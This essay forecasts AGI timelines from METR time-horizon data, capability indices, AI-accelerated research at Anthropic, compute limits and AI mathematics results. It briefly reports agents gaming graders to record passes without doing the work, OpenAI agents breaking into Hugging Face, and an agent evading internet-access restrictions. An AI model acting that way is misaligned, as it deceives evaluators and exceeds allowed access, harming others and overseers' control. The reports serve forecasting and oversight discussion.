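METR tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a much shorter 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.85, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one properly. The calculation still shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate chosen.

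A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, some of which a model may complete every time and others never. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell which tasks the model will complete may therefore get reliable work out of it despite the 50% success rate.

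In spring 2025, Todd extrapolated that the horizon would reach about six hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, more than double that, nine months before then.

### From 16 hours to the end of 2030

Suppose the 50% horizon was 16 hours at the end of March 2026, 57 months before the end of 2030. If it doubles every four months, as it has recently, it will double 14.25 times by the end of 2030 and reach about 310,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and early 2025, it will double about eight times and reach 4,500 hours, a little over two working years.

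The 80% horizon starts about five times shorter. By the end of 2030, it would reach about 30 working years at the faster pace and about five months at the slower one.

The 150-year figure cannot be taken literally, because no person has ever done a task that long alone and there would be no human time to measure. The calculation is still useful because even the slow trend leads to AI that can complete some two-year software projects. A sceptic who accepts that trend therefore has to argue that it will not continue, or that such a system would still lack something essential to AGI.

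### Two broader measures

Software is a small part of cognitive work. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The 17-point gain over 13 months would then mean that the horizon doubled about every four months. This agrees with METR's recent pace but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from the models that METR had tested.

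*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, tested 41 language models on ordinary work. The models attempted examples of more than 6,000 tasks, all at least partly text-based, from the US government's list of what each occupation involves. People with experience of the job rated the results on a nine-point scale, on which seven meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers scored seven or higher, about half were as good as an average worker's and 27% were better.

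The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that if progress continues at this rate, success at the minimum standard will reach 88% to 97% by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power or improvement in algorithms may slow.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models in this study. A model with a 60% chance of succeeding at one task had about a 53% chance at a task ten times as long. For the same increase in length, the METR curve for Mythos Preview implies a fall from 60% to about 18%. One explanation Mertens and colleagues consider is that the slope reflects how many steps depend on earlier ones. A long debugging job can fail at any of dozens of such steps, while a long report may have more pages without having more of these steps.

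Because the curve is flat, the same progress can look explosive or steady depending on how it is measured. On the MIT tasks, the length that models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks. Yet success on any particular task rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate takes more than two years to halve.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that this problem affects every measure of AI. No scale of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so a higher score usually means a better system without showing how much better. He concludes that nobody can say whether AI "itself" is improving exponentially. A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by extrapolating something she directly cares about, such as the share of a laboratory's research that AI can do unaided.

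### How far to trust the horizon figures

METR's suite has very few tasks long enough to test the newest models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the calculation above starts at the edge of what it could measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that includes much longer tasks. Its full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimated how long these tasks would take people, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

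The trend also depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from about 2 hours and 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Extending the two trends for 57 months gives horizons that differ by a factor of twelve.

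In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. An AI could go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. This counts against extrapolating from the years when horizons grew from 2 to 30 minutes. But it also means that the later growth, from half an hour to more than a day's work, took more improvement than growth by the same multiple had before.

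Cheating is another source of error, because an agent sometimes finds a way to make the marking program record a pass without doing the work. METR searches for such cases with software and then has several people review them. Its decisions can matter a lot for tasks near the limit of what a model can do. If an agent passes half of the 16-hour tasks and reviewers decide that a fifth of those passes were cheats, its success rate at that length drops to 40%. With the same slope, its 50% horizon drops from 16 hours to about 10.

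None of these faults means the rise isn't real. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of a factor of two in a model's horizon moves a projected date by only four months. An error in the doubling time matters much more, because its effect grows with every year of extrapolation.

### From tidy tasks to real research

The argument for 2030 is much weaker where it infers general ability from success on long tasks. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. The people it times are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. The tasks cover a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons to vary by several powers of ten across all economically valuable work. Its tasks are also much cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially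 when people judged the whole result instead of relying on a program to check it.

METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Todd had already described this weakness in judgement as the best case against his own conclusion. Laboratories train models on problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, but the choice of a research direction may take years to prove right or wrong.

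Real use inside the laboratories gives a better test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Kind of task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

These results are far below what METR's curve would suggest for very similar work. Agents' success rates also varied greatly by activity: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

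Naam puts the most emphasis on the gap between benchmarks and real work. He estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher. He also notes Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's capability index, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

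Part of the difference comes only from whose time one counts. Naam says that an expert in the area may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR pays. That could reduce OpenAI's factor of 33 to about 3, and messier work could account for the rest. Some failures may also reflect researchers' choices, since people who see agents improve tend to give them harder jobs.

The growth rate matters more than the gap. Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. OpenAI's published percentages roughly support this. If we treat the two ranges in the table as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit a curve like METR's, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every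 19 months. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, where they had usually failed, and apparently less on short ones, where they still made mistakes. The 80% figures are weak evidence because they extend the curve far below two hours, but on METR's own suite the two horizons have grown at very similar rates.

The next table shows when the 80% horizon would reach three lengths. The first pair of columns starts from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in March 2026, and the second pair starts from Naam's 16 minutes in October.

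| 80% horizon needed | Benchmark start, doubling every 4 months | Benchmark start, every 7 months | Real-work start, every 4 months | Real-work start, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| One working year | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 |
| Ten working years | Mid-2030 | Summer 2033 | Early 2032 | Spring 2036 |

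Someone who thinks the ability to complete month-long projects would be enough to automate AI research can accept Naam's starting point and still expect AI to have that ability before 2030. But if the 80% horizon on real work keeps doubling only every 19 months, it will not reach a working month until about 2041. Seven months of data is too little to tell which pace will last.

High reliability might also matter less than assumed in the table. If researchers can check a result quickly, they can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that works. Four attempts at a task with a 46% success rate would succeed at least once 91% of the time if the failures were independent. But GPT-5 failed at some tasks every time, so failures aren't independent and the real gain would be smaller. Extra attempts also hardly help where checking takes as long as doing the work.

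### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If automated research speeds up everything else, some of that acceleration should be visible before the automation is complete. The best evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026, which had access to unreleased models, training data and staff. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

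METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that share very uncertain. It thought the overall speed-up could be a factor of 1.3 to 3. If 80% of the gain from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The result surprised many informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors.) Anthropic had already reported figures of at least 1.5 and then 1.7 when it released new models. The higher estimate includes models it had not released, and the change of pace is much less obvious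 in the public models alone.

Readers have good reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR acknowledged that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Lewis's objection applies too. The index rose almost twice as many points a year, but that is almost twice as much progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale.

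Others explain the acceleration differently. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data. At OpenAI, the median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Economists would count these agents as an input, so it is hard to separate AI's contribution from the effect of higher spending.

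Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number. In informal polls, they said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but a speed-up of 12 for individuals can fit with one of 1.9 for the company. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

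With *s* = 12, the result is 1.9 when *f* is about 52%. The other 48% might be waiting for experiments to finish, deciding what to try, and checking results. Even infinitely fast AI would then raise the result only to about 2.1. A feedback loop that transforms the field requires AI to take over more *kinds* of work, because greater speed at the work it already does adds little. OpenAI's breakdown by activity is therefore more useful to a forecaster than an employee's estimate of her own productivity.

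The loop also has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down. If the next doubling of the horizon takes four months and every later doubling takes the same time, 14 doublings take 56 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because AI helps more and more, they take 31 months. If each takes 10% longer, because ideas get harder to find, they take 112 months. METR found that a steady exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve with ever-shorter doubling times, but nearly all of that data predates serious use of AI in AI research.

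METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view had changed several times during the investigation. People at Anthropic told METR that research still advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. On balance, the evidence makes a moderate speed-up likely but doesn't yet show that it will be self-reinforcing.

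### Why the chance may fall after 2030

Todd gave even odds of AGI in the years around 2030. Like Demski, he expected the yearly chance to fall if no breakthrough had come by then, because the inputs can't keep growing at their present rate.

Training compute has grown faster than chip spending and efficiency alone would allow. Todd estimated that each year spending on AI chips doubled and chips became about 1.6 times as efficient, which together give roughly threefold annual growth. Companies reached fourfold or more by devoting a larger share of their chips to training, but that share can't exceed 100%.

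The section on starting probabilities assumed that training compute grows fivefold a year, or 625-fold over four years. If chips improve 1.6-fold a year, they would provide about 6.6-fold of that growth, and companies would have to increase spending on the largest training run about 95-fold, for example from $1 billion to $95 billion. A company with enormous revenue may be able to afford that, but four more years at the same rate would bring the cost to about $9 trillion.

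There are physical limits as well as financial ones. Todd expected AI chips to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take at least 40%. He thought that TSMC, which makes the leading chips, could produce five times as many for AI without much trouble but would struggle to produce fifty times as many. Research staff are limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and no field can repeat that tenfold growth many times.

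Suppose the chance of AGI in any year is proportional to that year's growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, as in the simple model of a problem of unknown difficulty. After 2030, annual growth might fall from today's twelvefold to 2.25-fold, with compute and algorithms each contributing 50% a year. A year's progress at the old rate would then take about three years. The front-loaded forecast in the first section, which gives a 10% chance in each of the first four years, should therefore drop to about 3.3% a year rather than 1.35%. That would add another 19 percentage points to the total probability over the following ten years.

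This reasoning supports putting much of the probability of AGI before the early 2030s, but it doesn't determine how much. Someone who thinks that essential ideas are missing and that more compute won't reveal them can accept every figure on chips and electricity and still give AGI a low chance of arriving in any given year. The slowdown might also come gradually. If AI begins to do much of the research, the supply of human researchers will no longer limit progress.

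A reader can estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 by giving each premise a probability that assumes the previous ones are true. She might say 75% that progress on checkable tasks continues long enough for AI to do month-long projects before 2030, 35% that this is enough to automate most AI research, and 60% that automated research then produces AGI by the end of 2030. Multiplying these gives about 16%, and adding 4% for other routes, such as a breakthrough elsewhere, brings the total to 20%. Doubling the 35% would raise the total to about 36%, so her estimate depends mostly on how well success at long, tidy tasks predicts success at research. Todd's even odds were for AI that could meaningfully contribute to AI research, which he thought might come well before AI that could do almost all remote work.

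### What the pauses of 2026 do to a date

All these calculations concern when AGI would become technically possible if laboratories kept working at full speed, which they did not always do in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

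The delay to OpenAI's releases was short. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that the company had released version 6.2 of Astra by Thanksgiving. Even if all progress had stopped for two months, a horizon that doubles every four months would be only 29% shorter than otherwise, and every date in the table of horizons would be two months later.

A lasting slowdown would have a larger effect. If the leading laboratories halved their rate of progress from the start of 2027, they would reach the level otherwise expected at the end of 2028 only at the end of 2030. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for these laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI proposed in November measuring the pace by how well its base models predict text.

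A forecaster can include this by giving probabilities to delays of different lengths. Suppose she thinks that AGI has a 9% chance of being feasible by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, 15% by the end of 2029 and 20% by the end of 2030. If she gives a 50% chance to no delay, 30% to one year and 20% to two years, her chance of actual arrival by the end of 2030 is

0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.2 × 9% ≈ 16%.

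But she should not treat the two as independent. The laboratories paused because their agents had done dangerous things that weaker systems could not have done, so the same incidents are evidence both that capability is rising and that people will sometimes delay its use. A long pause becomes more likely as progress looks faster. Some people drew both conclusions from METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes how the alignment researcher Paul Christiano came to expect very rapid progress soon and called for a pause until safety had improved.

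Whether a pause delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If a company builds AGI but doesn't sell it, that delays the Forecasting Research Institute's date but not Davidson's. There is already a gap between building and selling models short of AGI. The systems behind Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up included three that it trained between July and October and had not released when METR published its report.

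## Testing the argument that essential ideas are missing

Someone can accept every trend in the previous section and still expect a long wait for AGI if she thinks AI can succeed at long, checkable tasks without some of the ideas that general intelligence needs. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a detailed case for this view in his 2025 exchange with Abram Demski.

Benson-Tilsen's argument has five steps.

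1. General intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer program doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel doesn't happen to be a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them.
4. So nobody knows much about how far away AGI is, though recent progress is some reason to expect it sooner.
5. Someone who knows that little should spread her probability over many decades.

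Most of the argument rests on the claim that there is no strong evidence. Demski agreed that AGI needs ideas and that programs don't contain them by default, though he expects them to be easier to find. He objected that this doesn't imply a long wait, since by the same reasoning the first bridge would be far off even while engineers were working on it. Benson-Tilsen replied that engineers make a bridge more likely, but that anyone who expects one within a few years should have seen its core elements work.

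He also thinks the ideas are hard to find. Natural selection acts on whole lives, so it can favour a genetic change that improves how a brain develops over twenty years. AI researchers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects them to find ideas that improve performance on quick, well-defined tasks and to miss many of the others.

Benson-Tilsen kept asking Demski what evidence could justify so much confidence. Suppose someone gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance before language models appeared and gives it 60% now. Her odds have gone from 1:9 to 3:2, so she must think the evidence since then was 13.5 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. Moving from 10% to 15% requires evidence only about 1.6 times as probable, and Benson-Tilsen said a forecast of 15% wouldn't have struck him as so strange.

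### Originating an idea and copying one

Benson-Tilsen's example of the child and the chair shows the ability he thinks is missing, which is working out a concept instead of taking it from someone else. Demski thinks language models can already do this a little. He cited an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which nobody had shown it. Benson-Tilsen thought it had merely attached a new label to concepts it already had. His reading seems fair for simple functions, since a model that knows how to multiply and add can recognise "triple it and add two" without forming a new concept.

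Demski worried that sceptics would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. One way to prevent this is to fix the test in advance. Benson-Tilsen disliked doing so, because good benchmarks need short tasks with clear answers, which he considers the wrong place to look. But he did list three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up unaided with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting as those people come up with;
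- do insightful science unaided;
- match the models of the day after training on 300 times less data.

### The missing update

In his earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argued that people had seen from language models that AI had become surprisingly general, but should also have concluded that conversation, coding and exam questions need less general intelligence than they had thought.

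This "missing update" can make a large difference. Suppose a reader in 2015 gave a 5% chance that a future system would have general intelligence. She thought the system would be 90% likely to converse fluently if it had general intelligence, and only 1% likely to if it didn't. Seeing it converse fluently should then raise her estimate from 5% to 83%. But if she decides that a system without general intelligence could easily learn to converse, and changes the 1% to 50%, the same observation raises her estimate from 5% to only 9%.

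The essay gives a reason for that change. When a person explains category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) well, we can infer that she would recognise its structures in a new setting. We can't infer this about a language model, because developers train it on a great deal of text about category theory and on short tasks that are easy to score. Demski had noticed the same weakness in 2025. Models explained textbook category theory to him without a mistake, then made basic errors when he asked something slightly unfamiliar. When they tried to prove new theorems, they tended to assume the conclusion.

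Demski accepted much of this and said he had expected such fluency to come with more understanding. But he also concluded that AI had improved mainly through scale and modest changes, which made him doubt that it needs once-a-century insights.

The missing update also matters less as AI masters more tasks. Each time, a sceptic can conclude that the task didn't need general intelligence after all. But if AI eventually masters every cognitive task, she will have no reason left to doubt that AGI in Davidson's sense has arrived, because his definition concerns only what a system can do.

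### Demski's replies

OpenAI changed how it trained language models twice in the few years before the exchange. With ChatGPT in late 2022, it added training on people's ratings of answers. In September 2024, it released a model also trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. Demski argues that each change raised the limit on what models could learn. A model that only imitates text can at best match the people who wrote it. Training on ratings raises the limit to how well people can recognise a good answer, and training on checkable problems raises it to what a computer can test, which may be far beyond human ability.

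Benson-Tilsen compared recent progress to a flood from an upstream dam whose gates are already fully open. He thought laboratories had gained a great deal from human writing but could do so only once, so it made little sense to extrapolate from that progress. If he were right, progress should have slowed as laboratories used up the available text. By late 2026 it had not slowed on the measures in the previous section, which suggests that checkable problems have become a second source of progress, though they may have limits too.

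Demski's second reply was that researchers can work on a model's weaknesses by trial and error, without a general theory of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen expects this to produce systems that do more and more tasks but are still not creative. Trial and error helps most when failures show up quickly, as they do in coding but not in choosing a research direction.

The two also disagreed about data. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. Demski reported that the entrants had matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. He had once thought this impossible for such networks, so the result persuaded him that their need for so much data isn't a fundamental flaw. Benson-Tilsen answered that GPT-2 is far worse than current models.

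A rough calculation shows how much remains to be done. A leading model of 2024 might have trained on 15 trillion words or parts of words. A 300th of that is 50 billion, which is still 500 times the BabyLM limit. Benson-Tilsen later said that his real standard was ten times what a well-read person has read by 40. If that person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, the standard is 2 billion words, or 1/7,500 of what the model used. BabyLM shows that small networks can learn grammar and simple facts from little text, but it is only weak evidence that a large one could learn physics that way.

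Demski's last reply was that AI might not need to be creative to bring AGI closer. He thinks AI research has lacked people to carry out its ideas. A professor may have a design that takes 30 years of graduate students' work to build. If AI could build it in weeks, people could test every neglected proposal in the literature and combine the ones that work. Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI would speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thought it unlikely to more than double the pace. He also doubts that the laboratories do much of that research. METR's findings at Anthropic imply that AI made progress there about 1.7 times as fast, which is just within his limit.

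By the end of the exchange, Demski thought AGI by 2030 would require either one or two more big changes in training, or enough progress from scale alone before the money ran out. His doubts about both lowered his estimate to about 30%.

### How quickly do the ideas come?

In his essay, Benson-Tilsen suggested modelling the wait with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for a given number of events to happen if they arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Here the events are ideas. If ideas arrive at an average rate of *r* a year and AGI needs *k* more, the chance of having them all within *t* years is

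P = 1 − e^(−*rt*) × Σ (*rt*)^*i* / *i*!, summing from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1.

Demski counted about one major change of method every two years. Benson-Tilsen thinks most researchers never have an idea of the kind AGI needs, so the table also shows an illustrative rate of one every fifteen years for the whole field. He did not propose that figure himself.

| Ideas still needed | Chance by end of 2030, one every 2 years | Chance by end of 2030, one every 15 years |
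|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 23% |
| 2 | 59% | 3% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

If the number of missing ideas is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, the chance is about 20% at the faster rate and just under 3% at the slower one. Those figures are close to the forecasts that Demski and Benson-Tilsen gave in 2025, even though both make the same assumption about how many ideas are missing. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about whether training on checkable problems was the kind of idea AGI needs or just useful engineering. A reader who can't decide could take a weighted average of the two columns.

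### LeCun, Marcus, Karpathy and a survey

Other well-known sceptics think different things are missing. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found his own company, considers language models the wrong kind of system. He wants AI to use video and other sensory data to learn how the world responds to actions, and then to plan with that knowledge. In 2022 he said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object on it. Models were answering questions like that correctly within a couple of years.

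LeCun has also argued that long answers from language models are bound to go wrong. If each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, a 570,000-word proof would have only a 0.3% chance of being right. The formula assumes that a model can never notice and correct a mistake, but models that reason at length often catch and fix their mistakes.

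The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data, and that developers need to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. At the end of 2024 he made an unusually testable bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten tasks they had listed. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-standard book, making a Nobel-standard discovery and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

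Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away. He said AI agents can't keep learning from experience the way an employee does, and don't use computers well enough. But he expects researchers to solve these problems with enough work, so his position is much closer to Todd's than to LeCun's.

A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, and found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can hold this view and still expect AGI soon. Demski, for example, defended about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, but said he would give less than 10% if laboratories did nothing until then except make training runs larger, so he could have answered with the 76%. Journalists often cite the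 survey as evidence against short timelines, but like the Cybernews poll, it didn't measure how long respondents think the missing ideas will take to find.

### From a false alarm to 372 results

Mathematics has become the best test of these views because it has famous open problems and strict standards of proof. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions that the person running a website about the problems had missed. LeCun was among those who mocked OpenAI. In February 2026 Scientific American reported that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math".

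That judgement lasted a few months at most. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as simple to explain and mathematically deep. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

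On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 problems, roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 open problems the company had given the model. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

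Leech and colleagues also report that only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, which counts against the dismissive explanation that the model simply searched until it found them. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. This counts against the explanation that OpenAI spent a fortune on brute force. However, that price covers only the successful attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total per success was about 11 times that amount.

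### How much of it is right?

OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but with a different proof from the paper's.

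| Result | Announced in 2026 | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | Lean proof that probably solves the problem but doesn't match the paper |
| 372 problems | 6 October | Complete Lean proofs for 42%; three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised |
| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions; disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |
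| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, half of another Millennium problem | 26 October | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean statement matches the problem |

According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error. The error invalidated one argument, and two other papers depended on the construction. These results can fail together, so counting each as an independent success would overstate the evidence.

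Many of the 372 results would survive even a high error rate. About 156 have complete Lean proofs. If all of those are correct and half of the others are wrong, 264 correct results will remain. If 63% of these are full solutions, there will still be 166 full solutions. The February judgement would be badly wrong even if most of the 372 results were incorrect.

### Do the proofs contain new ideas?

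An AI can solve an open problem without originating an idea. Benson-Tilsen said that AI's first few solutions to Erdős problems had changed his mind very little. He thinks many problems need only a lot of routine manipulation that nobody had got round to. He would be surprised if mathematicians began taking concepts from a model's reasoning and using them in further theory.

The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills results partly support him, because both followed a route that people had already identified. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to fall. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*,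 Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s, which would mean that the field lacked labour more than ideas.

That also supports Demski's last reply, that AI could transform research by carrying out ideas people already had but couldn't pursue. Balaban's programme seems to be a good example. Anyone who cites this proof as evidence that AI lacks creativity should also count it as evidence that AI may need less creativity than sceptics think.

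Nobody can yet say how original the other proofs are, because hardly anyone understands them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for her whole career. She found much of the paper on the conjecture unclear and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why. Mathematicians told NPR much the same about the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript. A badly written proof can still contain a brilliant idea, and readers may need a year or more to find out whether these do.

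OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its unit-distance result has already inspired further work. If mathematicians are reusing the construction itself, this comes close to the evidence that would surprise Benson-Tilsen. But it is one case rather than "many concepts", and OpenAI has an interest in describing the result this way.

He has also said that even if mathematicians did adopt AI's concepts, finding such concepts might turn out not to take much general intelligence either. This is another example of the missing update. He may be right, but if he would reinterpret a success this way, he can't claim much support from the lack of one so far.

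### Original work outside mathematics

Discovery has also accelerated in software security, another field with checkable answers. METR (2026) found that people reported security flaws far faster in 2026 than in 2025. In two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, most of the extra discoveries are credited to AI in the records. The rise was generally smaller for more serious flaws. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

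AI has done worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. This is close to what Benson-Tilsen predicted, since designing a good evaluation means working out what is worth measuring. But this was one kind of task, judged by one group, and people also produce many useless designs.

Some people with short timelines also distinguish work that needs new ideas from work that doesn't. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives just under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. Its accompanying forecast of very long time horizons covers only software tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking.

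### Turning the results into likelihood ratios

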